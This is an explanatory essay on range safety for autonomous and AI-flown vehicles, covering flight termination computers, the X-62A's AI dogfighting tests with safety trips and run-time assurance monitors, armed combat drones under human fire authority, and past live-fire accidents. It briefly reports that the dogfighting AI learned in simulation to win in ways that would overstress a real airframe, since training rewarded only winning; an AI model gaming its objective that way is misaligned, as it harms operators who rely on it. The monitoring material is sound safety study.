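In 2025 the press reported collisions and loss of control in the Navy's tests of drone boats. In one accident, a GARC drone boat advanced on a boat captain who was in the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that reproduces an account of the accident, traces it to an operator on the dock. The operator had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock meant to stop the boat from switching into autonomous mode. Another captain, who was towing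 a second drone boat, put his vessel between the man and the drone, and a third towboat pulled him out. He escaped serious injury.

The lock was meant to keep the autonomy software off until the boat was well out to sea. But an operator could remove it remotely with one wrong message, so it gave little protection against mistakes made on the dock. A physical button later added to the boats addresses this weakness because it does not rely on the operator sending the right message. In the accident, two other crews had to serve as the fallback. The rescue ended about three minutes after the drone went out of control. A BQM-74E at top speed would cover almost 26 nautical miles in that time.

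## Rockets that decide on board to end their own flight

In the time budget for the Chancellorsville run, human steps took up 17 of the 23.5 seconds between a failed turn and a crash into the sea. An autonomous flight termination system (AFTS) gives those steps to an on-board computer, which applies limits that the range approved before launch. American space rockets now routinely carry an AFTS, but most US missile tests still rely on a person with a transmitter.

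### From a position to a firing signal

The computer must first determine the vehicle's position. RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's flight termination standard, calls for at least two adequate and independent tracking sources, typically satellite navigation receivers and inertial units. An inertial unit calculates position by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding up the movements since launch. It needs no outside signal, but its errors grow over time. If it overstates acceleration by a constant thousandth of g, its position is wrong by about 18 metres after one minute and about 440 metres after five. A satellite receiver doesn't drift like this, but it can lose its signal.

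The rocket's guidance unit may serve as one of the sources of position data, but only if the system checks it against an independent source after every critical event in flight, such as a shock. Otherwise the termination computer might use the same false position that is sending the rocket off course.

The computer then combines the sources into one estimate, commonly with an extended Kalman filter (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025, *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*). The filter predicts the vehicle's position a moment later, compares the prediction with new measurements, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. For example, satellite navigation might put a rocket 1,000 metres from a boundary with a typical error of 10 metres, while the inertial unit puts it 1,030 metres away with a typical error of 20 metres. Each figure is weighted by the inverse square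 of its error, so the satellite figure counts four times as much and the combined estimate is 1,006 metres.

A combined estimate can also hide a possible boundary crossing. If one source puts the rocket just over the boundary and the other puts it well inside, the average may fall inside. RCC 319 therefore specifies what the computer must do when the sources disagree or fail.

| State of the tracking sources | Required action |
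|---|---|
| The sources disagree, but none shows a violation | Continue |
| One adequate source shows a violation and the other shows a normal flight | Terminate |
| One source fails, and the other is adequate and shows no violation | Continue |
| No adequate source remains | Terminate before the vehicle could break a safety limit |

A source can be inadequate even while it produces positions. For example, a satellite receiver can "coast" along an old path, as the Aegis display on Chancellorsville probably did.

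When the computer loses all tracking data, it may wait for a short period called green time, the minimum time in which the vehicle could endanger anyone. In a hypothetical example, a rocket's predicted impact point is 30 kilometres inside the boundary, and the sharpest possible turn would move that point toward the boundary at 2 kilometres per second. The rocket could become dangerous after 15 seconds. If the termination equipment takes one second to act, the computer can wait 14 seconds for the data to return.

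Planners work out the boundaries before the flight and store them in tables of mission data, with a digital signature to reveal tampering. The tables can also hold rules about how the vehicle flies. The computer should end the flight if the rocket goes straight up instead of turning onto its course, can no longer reach orbit, or tumbles. It can detect tumbling because the predicted impact point stops moving. Violent motion may damage the termination equipment, so the computer has to act before that happens.

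Before launch, the bigger worry is that the system might fire with people nearby. A hazardous system needs at least three inhibits, each of which blocks firing. Ground staff also control two separate power inputs, and the computer cannot fire unless both are on. Logic Arm powers the processors so that engineers can test the computer on the vehicle, and Master Arm powers the firing output. Staff normally arm the termination system before the engine's ignition circuits, but some missiles arm their termination system only after they start moving. In that case, the arming sequence may depend on no more than three independent events, and the guidance computer may supply any of them only if it meets the same standard as the termination equipment.

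During flight, the system may disarm itself only when at least two different conditions, such as elapsed time and altitude, show that the stage has reached orbit or cannot reach a populated area.

The system triggers termination through duplicate circuits with separate paths to the explosive or the engine valves. If one termination computer fails, any other that still works carries on. If the last working computer detects its own failure, it must end the flight. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, termination may only require closing valves, with at least one in the fuel line and one in the oxidiser line. Each valve must be able to stop the thrust on its own.

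The computer has only narrow autonomy, since it does not choose a route or a target or learn in flight. Engineers can write down the correct response to every row of the table and check that the software gives it, which they cannot do for a learned controller. For the same reason, run-time assurance uses a simple, verified monitor to oversee a complex controller such as an AI pilot.

### Why the space ranges changed over

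Distance was one reason, because ground links become unreliable beyond the radio horizon. Agte and colleagues put that horizon at typically 40 to 60 kilometres, which is consistent with a low-flying missile. A range can extend its reach with relay aircraft, but these need their own crews, fuel and radio frequencies. It can also bounce signals off the lower atmosphere, but they lose roughly 120 to 155 decibels over 100 kilometres, so at best a trillionth of the transmitted power arrives. Shortwave signals reflected from higher up can cross a continent, but their reliability changes from minute to minute and depends on the time of day and solar activity.

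Relaying a signal through a satellite in high orbit adds at least 240 milliseconds of travel time. Newer low-orbit networks can cut the delay to tens of milliseconds, far less than the four seconds the Iridium prototype sometimes needed. Ranges still have no settled way to certify a commercial network to carry safety commands.

Ground equipment is also expensive to keep running. Agte and colleagues cite a Space Force colonel, Pat Youngson, who in 2022 listed threats to it, including the weather and animals that dig and chew near the radars. With the decision on board, a range needs fewer radars and less telemetry, the data that a vehicle radios to the ground, and can launch more often. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force*, the on-board system allowed SpaceX to launch three Falcon 9 rockets within 11 days. Space Systems Command's *Spaceport of The Future (SOTF) Strategic Guidance*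 (2023) sets a goal that, by October 2028, staff should be able to switch between prepared mission set-ups in an hour or less for launches with on-board termination.

The third reason is speed. If a computer took one second instead of the 17 that people used in the Chancellorsville budget, the whole sequence would take 7.5 seconds, and the drone would cover about 2 kilometres instead of 6.2. An AFTS would still be awkward to use in that test, because the ship moves and the boundary around it has to move too. Boundaries can be updated during flight, but the updates need extra verification and explicit approval from the range.

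NASA began developing such a system in the early 2000s. On 5 April 2006 it flew its first test unit from White Sands on a two-stage sounding rocket, a type that carries instruments to high altitude without entering orbit. The unit had two processors and took its position from two GPS receivers. Later demonstrations included road tests and more sounding rocket flights.

The first operational use of an autonomous flight termination system was on 19 February 2017, when SpaceX launched a Falcon 9. *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, called it the first launch with such a system.

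In a November 2019 memorandum quoted by Defense Daily (2020), Raymond told space launch users of the Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral and the Western Range at Vandenberg to switch to what the Air Force calls autonomous flight safety systems by 1 October 2025. The ranges would support command destruct for existing test programmes until 1 October 2030. After that, any programme that still relied on a person to send the command would have to provide its own equipment. Space Systems Command confirmed in 2023 that ground-based termination services would stop at the end of fiscal year 2030. Vandenberg's safety office still lists the 2025 requirement for launch companies on its portal (Space Launch Delta 30, *Flight Termination System*).

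### Missile tests still use the radio

Two months after the 2025 deadline, Agte and colleagues wrote that the technology was standard in NASA and Space Force launches but that the other services had not yet adopted it, except in vertical launches, where programmes were starting to. Agte works for the Navy's aviation command and Santos for the sea range at Point Mugu, where the Chancellorsville accident happened, so they are well placed to know what the Navy uses. They also want the services to switch to it, and they base their case for the savings largely on programme documents and manufacturers' material, though they acknowledge that the savings in money and time depend on the mission.

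The HARM, an anti-radar missile that the military approved for full production in 1983, is an example of the old approach. Production ended in the early 2000s, but a team still builds new telemetry and termination units for it because each test missile needs one. The units depend on a line of sight to the ground, as they did forty years ago.

Raymond's deadlines put only limited pressure on such programmes. He sent the memorandum to the Navy's strategic missile office and the Missile Defense Agency, among others, and any tests they fly from Cape Canaveral or Vandenberg will face the 2030 cut-off. The memorandum does not bind Point Mugu or White Sands. RCC 319 applies there, and it lets an AFTS replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Without that approval, a programme can carry an AFTS only alongside the radio receiver and has to pay for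 both.

A missile also has less room than a space rocket for duplicate receivers, processors and batteries, and Agte and colleagues list size, weight and power among the limits on test equipment. An AFTS is most useful on the missiles that fly furthest beyond the horizon, but even there it has to fit alongside the seeker and the fuel.

### Certifying the computer and its map

An AFTS moves much of the range safety work from the day of the flight to the months before it. Engineers have to show that the equipment survives heat, cold, vibration and shock. Electronic parts go through at least ten cycles of heating and cooling to expose early faults, then eight more as an acceptance test. The hardware has to meet the same 0.999 reliability requirement as a radio-controlled system.

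Software was a later addition to the rules. At a meeting that NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* describes, range safety specialists discussed a gap in the 2014 edition of RCC 319, which referred to other documents for autonomous systems and had no software requirements of its own. The current edition has a long appendix on the subject. It sorts the software into three classes:

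| Class | What the software does | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Evaluates the safety limits and starts termination | Reviews of design and code, independent assessment, testing |
| Support-critical | Starts processors, loads programs, handles communication | Written requirements and testing |
| Non-critical | Records such things as processor temperature | No safety requirements |

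Developers may use these classes only if they partition the system so that software in one part cannot interfere with another. Without partitions, all of the software counts as safety-critical. A company therefore has good reason to keep the software that decides whether to end the flight small and separate.

The independent assessors must normally come from outside the developer's company. They report directly to range safety staff, and the developer may not screen their findings first. Part of their job is to derive equations from the finished code and compare them with those in the design, which can reveal a mistake that the programmer's own tests would repeat.

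Engineers also use fault injection, causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. They might cut off one receiver, feed in a sudden jump in position or stop a processor. The answers in the first table show what should happen in each case.

They then test the termination rules on many simulated flights with random variations in tracking and performance. The computer must end every flight that breaks a limit, without ending normal flights that stray a little. By the rule used earlier for drone crash rates, about 3,000 normal simulated flights without a false alarm would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000. That many flights are easy to simulate, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. More runs will not reveal a kind of receiver fault that nobody has modelled.

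The mission data needs its own checks, because even a computer that works perfectly could make the wrong decision if a boundary is wrong. RCC 319 recommends a cyclic redundancy check, in which the system calculates a short number from the loaded data and compares it with the expected one. With a 16-bit number, random corruption would go undetected in about one in 65,536 cases. The check confirms that the computer received the file intact, but it can't detect a boundary that a planner drew in the wrong place.

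Vandenberg therefore expects launch companies to go through a separate validation campaign, with its own timeline and test cases, for each mission data load. Its portal also compares the capabilities and deficiencies of each release of the Core Autonomous Safety System, the flight software it offers guidance on. Each validation campaign has to fit with the push for faster launches. Space Systems Command wants a full flight safety analysis for a repeat customer within 72 hours, and ideally within 24. Most of the earlier work should still be valid for a familiar rocket on a familiar path, but a new missile that changes between tests will not have that advantage.

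### Ending a good flight or missing a bad one

A termination system can fail by destroying a vehicle that was flying properly or by letting a dangerous one keep flying. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on termination systems for commercial launches, counts both as reliability failures.

In May 2017, safety officials on the ground ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, although the rocket was sound. Four minutes after it launched from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand, when it was at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. The officials followed standard procedure in ending the flight, and the system on board shut down the engines. In a statement quoted in NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis*, Rocket Lab blamed a "data loss time out" caused by telemetry equipment that a contractor had configured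 incorrectly. Data from the company's own receiving equipment confirmed that the rocket had been on its planned path.

The company had an interest in this conclusion, since it meant that the rocket's design was good. Still, its engineers spent two months on the investigation and reviewed more than 25,000 channels of data, according to *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The FAA oversaw the work and was to review the findings, according to the statement in SpaceNews.

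The officials do not seem to have made a mistake. They had no reliable data, and the time-out exists because a rocket can become dangerous while nobody can track it. An AFTS would probably have let this Electron continue, because it gets the rocket's position from onboard sensors and does not need the ground link. But an AFTS has a similar time-out for its own sensors, so a fault that disabled all of them would also end a good flight.

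A similar mistake with ground equipment had the opposite result in the Chancellorsville accident, and the fuel cut-off on the runaway V-2 of 1947 came too late to help. A termination command is only useful if the vehicle stops where it should, and RCC 319 calls for an analysis of how the vehicle will break up as well as tests of the parts that send the signal. The FAA draft counts the reliability of equipment as zero if it might not survive the conditions in which a range would need it.

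Designers can reduce one kind of error fairly easily by accepting more of the other. Suppose that a single firing channel fails to fire once in 100 times when needed, and fires by mistake on one flight in 1,000. If two such channels fail independently, the designer has this choice:

| Arrangement | Fails to fire when needed | Fires by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
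| Two channels, either can fire | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two channels, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

RCC 319 uses both approaches. A violation shown by one adequate tracking source is enough to end a flight. For a loss of radio signal, a range can connect two fail-safe receivers so that neither acts unless the other has also lost the signal or its power. The difference makes sense because a violation is direct evidence of danger, while a loss of signal in one receiver may only mean that the receiver is broken.

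The figures in the table also hold only if the channels fail independently. Two computers running the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment, so a second computer adds little protection against a programming error. The standard prohibits credible software faults that the channels share, and suggests an independent circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working normally.

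How many good vehicles a range should be willing to lose depends on how the harm from continuing a dangerous flight compares with the harm from destroying a good vehicle. If the first is 99 times as great, ending the flight is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. By that reasoning a range will sometimes destroy a vehicle that is probably fine, and the Electron officials may have been in that position. Officials don't do this calculation during a flight, but use the time-out as a rough substitute, set beforehand when there is time to think.

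A wrongful termination loses the range user the vehicle, the payload and perhaps months of work, while a failure to terminate may harm people who had no part in the test. RCC 319 reflects this difference in a small exception to its software classes. Software that could end a flight by mistake may go into the less strict support-critical class if it cannot endanger staff or block a necessary termination. The programme must first accept the added mission risk in writing, and the Council still strongly recommends the stricter class.

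The public also has some stake in avoiding wrongful terminations. The Council points out that if a mission ends safely but nobody finds the cause, the same fault may recur on a later flight at a more dangerous moment.

The safer way for the termination system to fail changes during a single launch. RCC 319 recommends that a software failure before launch disable the system, because an accidental explosion could kill the crew working around the rocket. After launch, the same failure should end the flight. Once the rocket has reached orbit, a failure should disable the system again.

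## AI-flown aircraft on test ranges, from the X-62A to armed combat drones

A rocket's termination computer can respond to a bad flight only by ending it. An aircraft that still responds to its controls can recover, so a test team can let unproven software fly it and take back control when the software makes a mistake. On the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for research, a computer takes control from the software and then gives it to a pilot in the cockpit. The Air Force's new combat drones have no cockpit, and two types fired missiles in 2026.

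### Safety trips and safety pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used the X-62A for more than two decades to test flight controls. In late 2022 the school and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, let AI software fly it. The software had learned to dogfight through billions of simulated runs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, it consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Training improves only what the designers reward, so software can learn to win in ways that would wreck a real aircraft. The team added the missing rules before the first flight.

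TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team reprogrammed the software almost daily. The U.S. Air Force counts more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over those flights. After the first of them, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the jet flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defensively and then on the attack, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Jets closing head-on at 500 metres per second cover that distance in 1.2 seconds, so a safety pilot has to act well before then.

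The team did not alter the jet's older system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, who flew as a safety pilot in the programme, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He also said that every AI flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* attributes the Air Force's historical prohibition on machine learning in such a role to the high risk and the lack of independent control, which the trips provide.

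Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. The Air Force said they did not need to disengage it during the dogfights either. These statements do not show how often, if ever, the software reached its limits, because a trip disconnects it before the pilot touches anything and none of the accounts gives the number of trips.

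The number of flights is also small. By the rule used earlier for crash rates, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a takeover rate as high as about one flight in seven. That calculation assumes the software stayed the same, but the team changed it almost every day. Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified.

Safety pilots also handle problems that a monitor does not cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft as wingman to another. The safety software keeps the wingman from hitting the lead aircraft, but if a third aircraft comes close, the wingman's safety pilot takes over until the third aircraft has moved away. The plan also leaves extra space between the aircraft to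 give the pilot room to recover, and it describes the pilot as the last line of safety. Without a pilot aboard, other software or someone on the ground has to do this job.

### How run-time assurance works

The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes control from a complex controller just before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The monitor predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over now, and a switching rule uses the prediction to decide which controller flies. The backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to a safe condition. F-16s already have such a system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground.

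Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres per second straight towards the boundary of its test area, and the backup manoeuvre is a level turn at 3 g. The jet takes one second to roll into the turn and covers 200 metres in that time. The turn has a radius of about 1,440 metres, so the jet gets that much closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. The backup therefore needs about 1,640 metres in total. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the jet moves 20 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over about 1,660 metres from the boundary.

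A fixed margin of 1,660 metres would be simpler, but it would often interrupt the test unnecessarily, because the same jet needs only about 290 metres to turn away if it approaches the boundary at 30 degrees. The monitor predicts the manoeuvre from the jet's actual position and heading, so the experimental software can use much more of the range.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write this prediction as a single number:

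h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

Here x is the aircraft's present state, including its position, speed and attitude, h is its distance inside the limit, and φ_b(θ, x) is the state the aircraft would reach after θ seconds under the backup controller. The first part of the formula checks that the aircraft would end up in a small region, such as steady level flight well inside the limit, where the backup controller can keep it from then on. The second part finds how close the aircraft would come to the limit during the next T seconds.

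If h_I is zero or more, the backup still works. The jet heading straight at the boundary from 2,000 metres away would get no closer to it than 360 metres. From 1,500 metres, h_I would be −140 metres, so the jet would cross the boundary even if the backup took over at once.

The switching rule follows from this number. Before passing on each command from the learned controller, the monitor predicts the state that command would lead to. If the backup would still work from that state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it still works. As long as the aircraft starts in a safe state and the predictions are right, it stays within the limit for the whole flight.

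This argument does not depend on how the learned controller works or what it commands. Engineers have to verify the model of the aircraft, the backup controller and the prediction code, all of which, unlike the network, they can write down and check. A network with 20 inputs at only ten levels each has 10^20 possible input combinations, which would take about three million years to check at a million per second. There are more efficient methods than checking every case, but engineers would also lack an agreed right answer for most cases in a dogfight.

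The monitor's proof also stays valid when the team retrains the network, because the network was never part of it, whereas a flight record loses much of its value. On the X-62A, the team could change the AI almost daily because the safety trips stayed the same. I think this is the main practical advantage of run-time assurance for a test programme.

However, the predictions depend on the model of the aircraft. A monitor that assumes a tighter turn than the jet can fly will act too late. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a test of this problem. The researchers designed a safety controller using a simple aircraft model, then tried it on a more detailed simulation of the X-62A with time delays and a neural network as the pilot. They tuned the controller's parameters to keep the aircraft within its limits.

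A monitor can also enforce only limits that engineers can express in numbers the aircraft can measure, such as altitude, g and distance to a boundary. It therefore cannot check whether the object ahead is the right target.

Switching abruptly to the backup also causes problems, because it takes all control away from the pilot or AI and often spoils the test. Singletary and colleagues therefore built a system called Guardrails, which blends the backup's commands with those of the pilot or AI. The mixture depends on a number λ, which rises from 0, where the pilot or AI has full control, to 1, where the backup does, as the aircraft gets closer to the edge of its safe region. If the pilot commands 40 degrees of bank towards the boundary and the backup commands 40 degrees away from it, a simple proportional mixture gives 20 degrees towards the boundary at a λ of 0.25, level wings at 0.5, and the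 full 40 degrees away at 1.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards. The system enforced limits on g and altitude, a geographic boundary, and combinations of these. The pilots tried to break the limits, and the system prevented this every time. This is good evidence for the monitor, because the proof applies equally to commands from a person and from a network. But a human pilot was flying on all five flights, and software can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move the stick.

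### An early watchdog on a small drone

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take control at the end of a recovery. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing tried an alternative, Johns Hopkins University's TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), on a hand-launched drone called the Lynx. According to Kucinski's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*, TACE sits between the AI computer and the autopilot. It monitors the AI's commands and passes back the drone's position, speed and orientation.

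When the Lynx approached a virtual border, this "autonomy watchdog" redirected it to a safety area. The safety area replaces the safety pilot by giving the drone somewhere to wait while people decide what to do next. Over three days, the team also had the drone follow a simulated ground vehicle without human commands.

A small drone was a sensible place to start because it is slow and a crash does little damage. TACE needs a working autopilot because it can only replace the AI's bad commands with better ones. If the autopilot miscalculates, a watchdog like TACE has no other way to fly the aircraft. In 2026, an autopilot error destroyed one of the Air Force's new drones.

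### Jets without a pilot aboard

The BQM-177A target drones that flew with AI software at Point Mugu on 5 August 2025 were much faster than the Lynx. Shield AI's Hivemind software is designed to plan routes and carry out manoeuvres from live sensor data. The Navy first cleared the flights through its safety and airworthiness process, according to Scott's *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target*. The test also demonstrated a hand-off of control, presumably between Hivemind and the drone's ordinary control system.

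A hand-off is the nearest equivalent to disconnecting the AI on the X-62A. If a person on the ground has to order it, that person must first notice the problem, and the radio link must work. Scott does not mention a termination system or a run-time monitor. The BQM-177A imitates subsonic anti-ship missiles, so the Navy may eventually want an AI-flown BQM-177A to attack a ship in an exercise. The hand-off would then have to happen within a few seconds, which is all the time the controllers had in the Chancellorsville accident.

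The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing larger jets, armed drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October, without an operator using a stick and throttle, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* reports. The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026 and wants more than 150 of the aircraft before the end of the decade.

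On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from Gray Butte, General Atomics' own airfield in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new high-performance design for this drone. Flights resumed about six weeks later with corrected software.

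An autopilot needs both figures to decide how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot has calculated, for example, the same movement raises the nose more than intended. General Atomics' statement did not give the size or direction of the error, so this may not be how the accident happened. The fault was in a part of the aircraft more basic than the software that makes tactical decisions, and a machine-learned pilot would depend on it as much as a human one. The company did not blame the tactical software.

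Such an error could also defeat run-time assurance. A monitor with the wrong weight and centre of gravity would predict the wrong recovery and might approve a manoeuvre from which the aircraft could not recover. Even a monitor with the right figures would have to send its commands through the faulty autopilot.

After the crash, the company said its procedures and safeguards had worked as intended, according to GeekWeek's Polish-language article *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie*. It did not specify the safeguards in that statement, and the one that mattered may have been the empty desert. An FTS could have done little for a drone already coming down near its own airfield.

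Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that the Air Force would rather lose aircraft in testing than discover faults in service. The approach worked here because the fault appeared over empty ground and the company corrected it. It helps less with faults that appear only under conditions the tests leave out. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the conditions missing from X-62A flights.

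### Who ordered the missile firings

The YFQ-44A was the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fire a missile. The U.S. Air Force photo caption *Test phase* (2026) dates the flight to 10 July 2026. The drone took off from Edwards and launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force called this a live-fire test, but a spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026), which presumably means it had a working motor but no warhead.

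The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. General Atomics announced the shot on 30 November in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) and said the test was based at China Lake, a Navy range in California. The target was again digital, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). On 4 December, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported a first firing, which appears to be the same November shot. It was the first for the YFQ-42A, but the YFQ-44A had fired four months earlier.

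| | YFQ-44A, July 2026 | YFQ-42A, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Inert AIM-120 | AIM-120; warhead not specified |
| Target | Digital | Digital |
| Who ordered the shot | A human operator | Not specified; programme policy requires a human operator |
| Termination equipment | Not specified | Not specified |

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". Anduril's account of the July test, quoted by TWZ, is consistent with this. The company's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The policy covers the whole programme, so it should have applied in November too, although neither General Atomics nor DefenseScoop identifies who gave the order to fire. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42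 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that, before the November shot, the team checked that the drone carried out operator commands precisely.

On this evidence, the YFQ-44A was not acting as an autonomous weapon in July, because a person chose to attack the target. But General Dale White said in the Air Force's statement that such a drone could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". How much the human decision matters depends on those parameters. If the operator orders an attack on one track, the software has few choices left to make. If the operator authorises attacks on any hostile aircraft in a large block of airspace, the software chooses the target, even though a person gave the order. The statement does not give the parameters of the July test.

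When a drone fires a missile, the range must also contain the missile. The missile can go astray even if the drone flies as planned, and a missile fired at a digital target still has to come down somewhere on the range. The missile therefore needs its own hazard area and, if it could leave that area, its own means of termination.

At 650 miles per hour, the speed in the December headline, the drone could also stray 50 kilometres in less than three minutes. RCC 323 would therefore call for an FTS or another proven safeguard. It would be surprising if the Air Force had flown either drone without such a safeguard, but its July statement does not describe one.

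### Which layers could go to war

An uncrewed test aircraft can have four layers of protection in place of the safety pilot. The table lists them in the order a test team would want to use them, from the smallest interruption to the loss of the aircraft.

| Layer | When it acts | What has to work | In combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time monitor | The aircraft is about to cross a limit | Sensors, aircraft model, autopilot | Can stay aboard, with suitable limits |
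| Remote operator | A person notices a problem | Radio link, autopilot, time to react | Available only while the link works |
| Return-home routine | The link fails | Navigation, autopilot, a safe route | Can stay aboard, with a new route for each mission |
| FTS | The aircraft would otherwise leave the boundary | Termination equipment, independent tracking, empty ground below | Equipment could stay aboard; the rest belongs to the range |

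The first three of these layers all act through the autopilot, so a fault like the one on the YFQ-42A could disable them together. A false position could also mislead both the monitor and the return-home routine. Only the FTS can work without the systems that fly the aircraft, provided the range gives it separate power and a separate signal, or a rule-based termination unit with its own tracking sources.

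The monitor is the easiest layer to take into combat. F-16s already carry automatic ground-collision avoidance, which is as useful in war as on a range. The Air Force would have to reconsider the other limits. The boundary of a desert range would not apply over a battlefield, and a g limit that is sensible in a test might stop a drone from escaping a missile. Each new set of limits also needs checking before the flight, and a unit at war may have little time to do it.

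A return-home routine needs similar preparation. On a range, staff check that the route stays within the assigned airspace. In war, the home base may have moved or come under attack, and friendly air defences have to recognise an aircraft approaching without radio contact. The enemy could also use a false satellite signal to send the aircraft to the wrong place.

The flight termination system depends most on the range. A drone in combat could still carry the receiver and explosive charge, but it would not have the range safety officer, tracking instruments or cleared ground. Without them, a person might not know when to send the termination command or whom the wreckage would hit. If the drone had a fail-safe that triggered on loss of signal, an enemy could bring it down with a jammer.

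The Air Force's policy depends on the remote operator, because only that person may decide to release a weapon. On a range, staff can keep other users off the radio frequency that links the operator to the drone, and they can cancel the test if the link is poor. In combat, an enemy will try to break the link when it matters most. If the drone has not yet received an order to attack, it can hold its fire and return to base. The harder case is when the link fails after the operator has ordered an attack but before the drone has fired, because the operator can no longer cancel the order. The Air Force's July statement does not cover that case.

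## Live-fire exercises in which the weapon engaged the wrong target: 2001 and 2007

A weapon fired at the right target can still hit the wrong one if it then turns towards something else. On 4 October 2001, during a Ukrainian air-defence exercise, a missile meant for a target drone destroyed a Russian airliner carrying 78 people over the Black Sea. In October 2007, at Lohatla in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun swung away from its targets and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers.

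### How the missile could follow an airliner

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154, was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk at about 11,100 metres. Near Feodosia, on the Crimean coast, a Ukrainian unit was firing the S-200, a Soviet missile system built to shoot down bombers at long range. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, the missile missed its target drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it. The cabin lost pressure, a fire broke out and the aircraft fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

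The S-200 uses semi-active homing, as CSIS's *S-200 (SA-5 Gammon)* describes. A radar on the ground keeps a continuous beam on the target, and the seeker, a receiver in the missile's nose, guides the missile towards the reflected energy. The seeker has no transmitter, so it needs the ground radar until the missile explodes. Felstead's *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down* calls the seeker active, which would mean that it had its own transmitter, but this appears to be a mistake.

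Ignoring losses in the air, the strength of the echo at the seeker follows a simple rule:

echo strength ∝ σ / (R₁² × R₂²)

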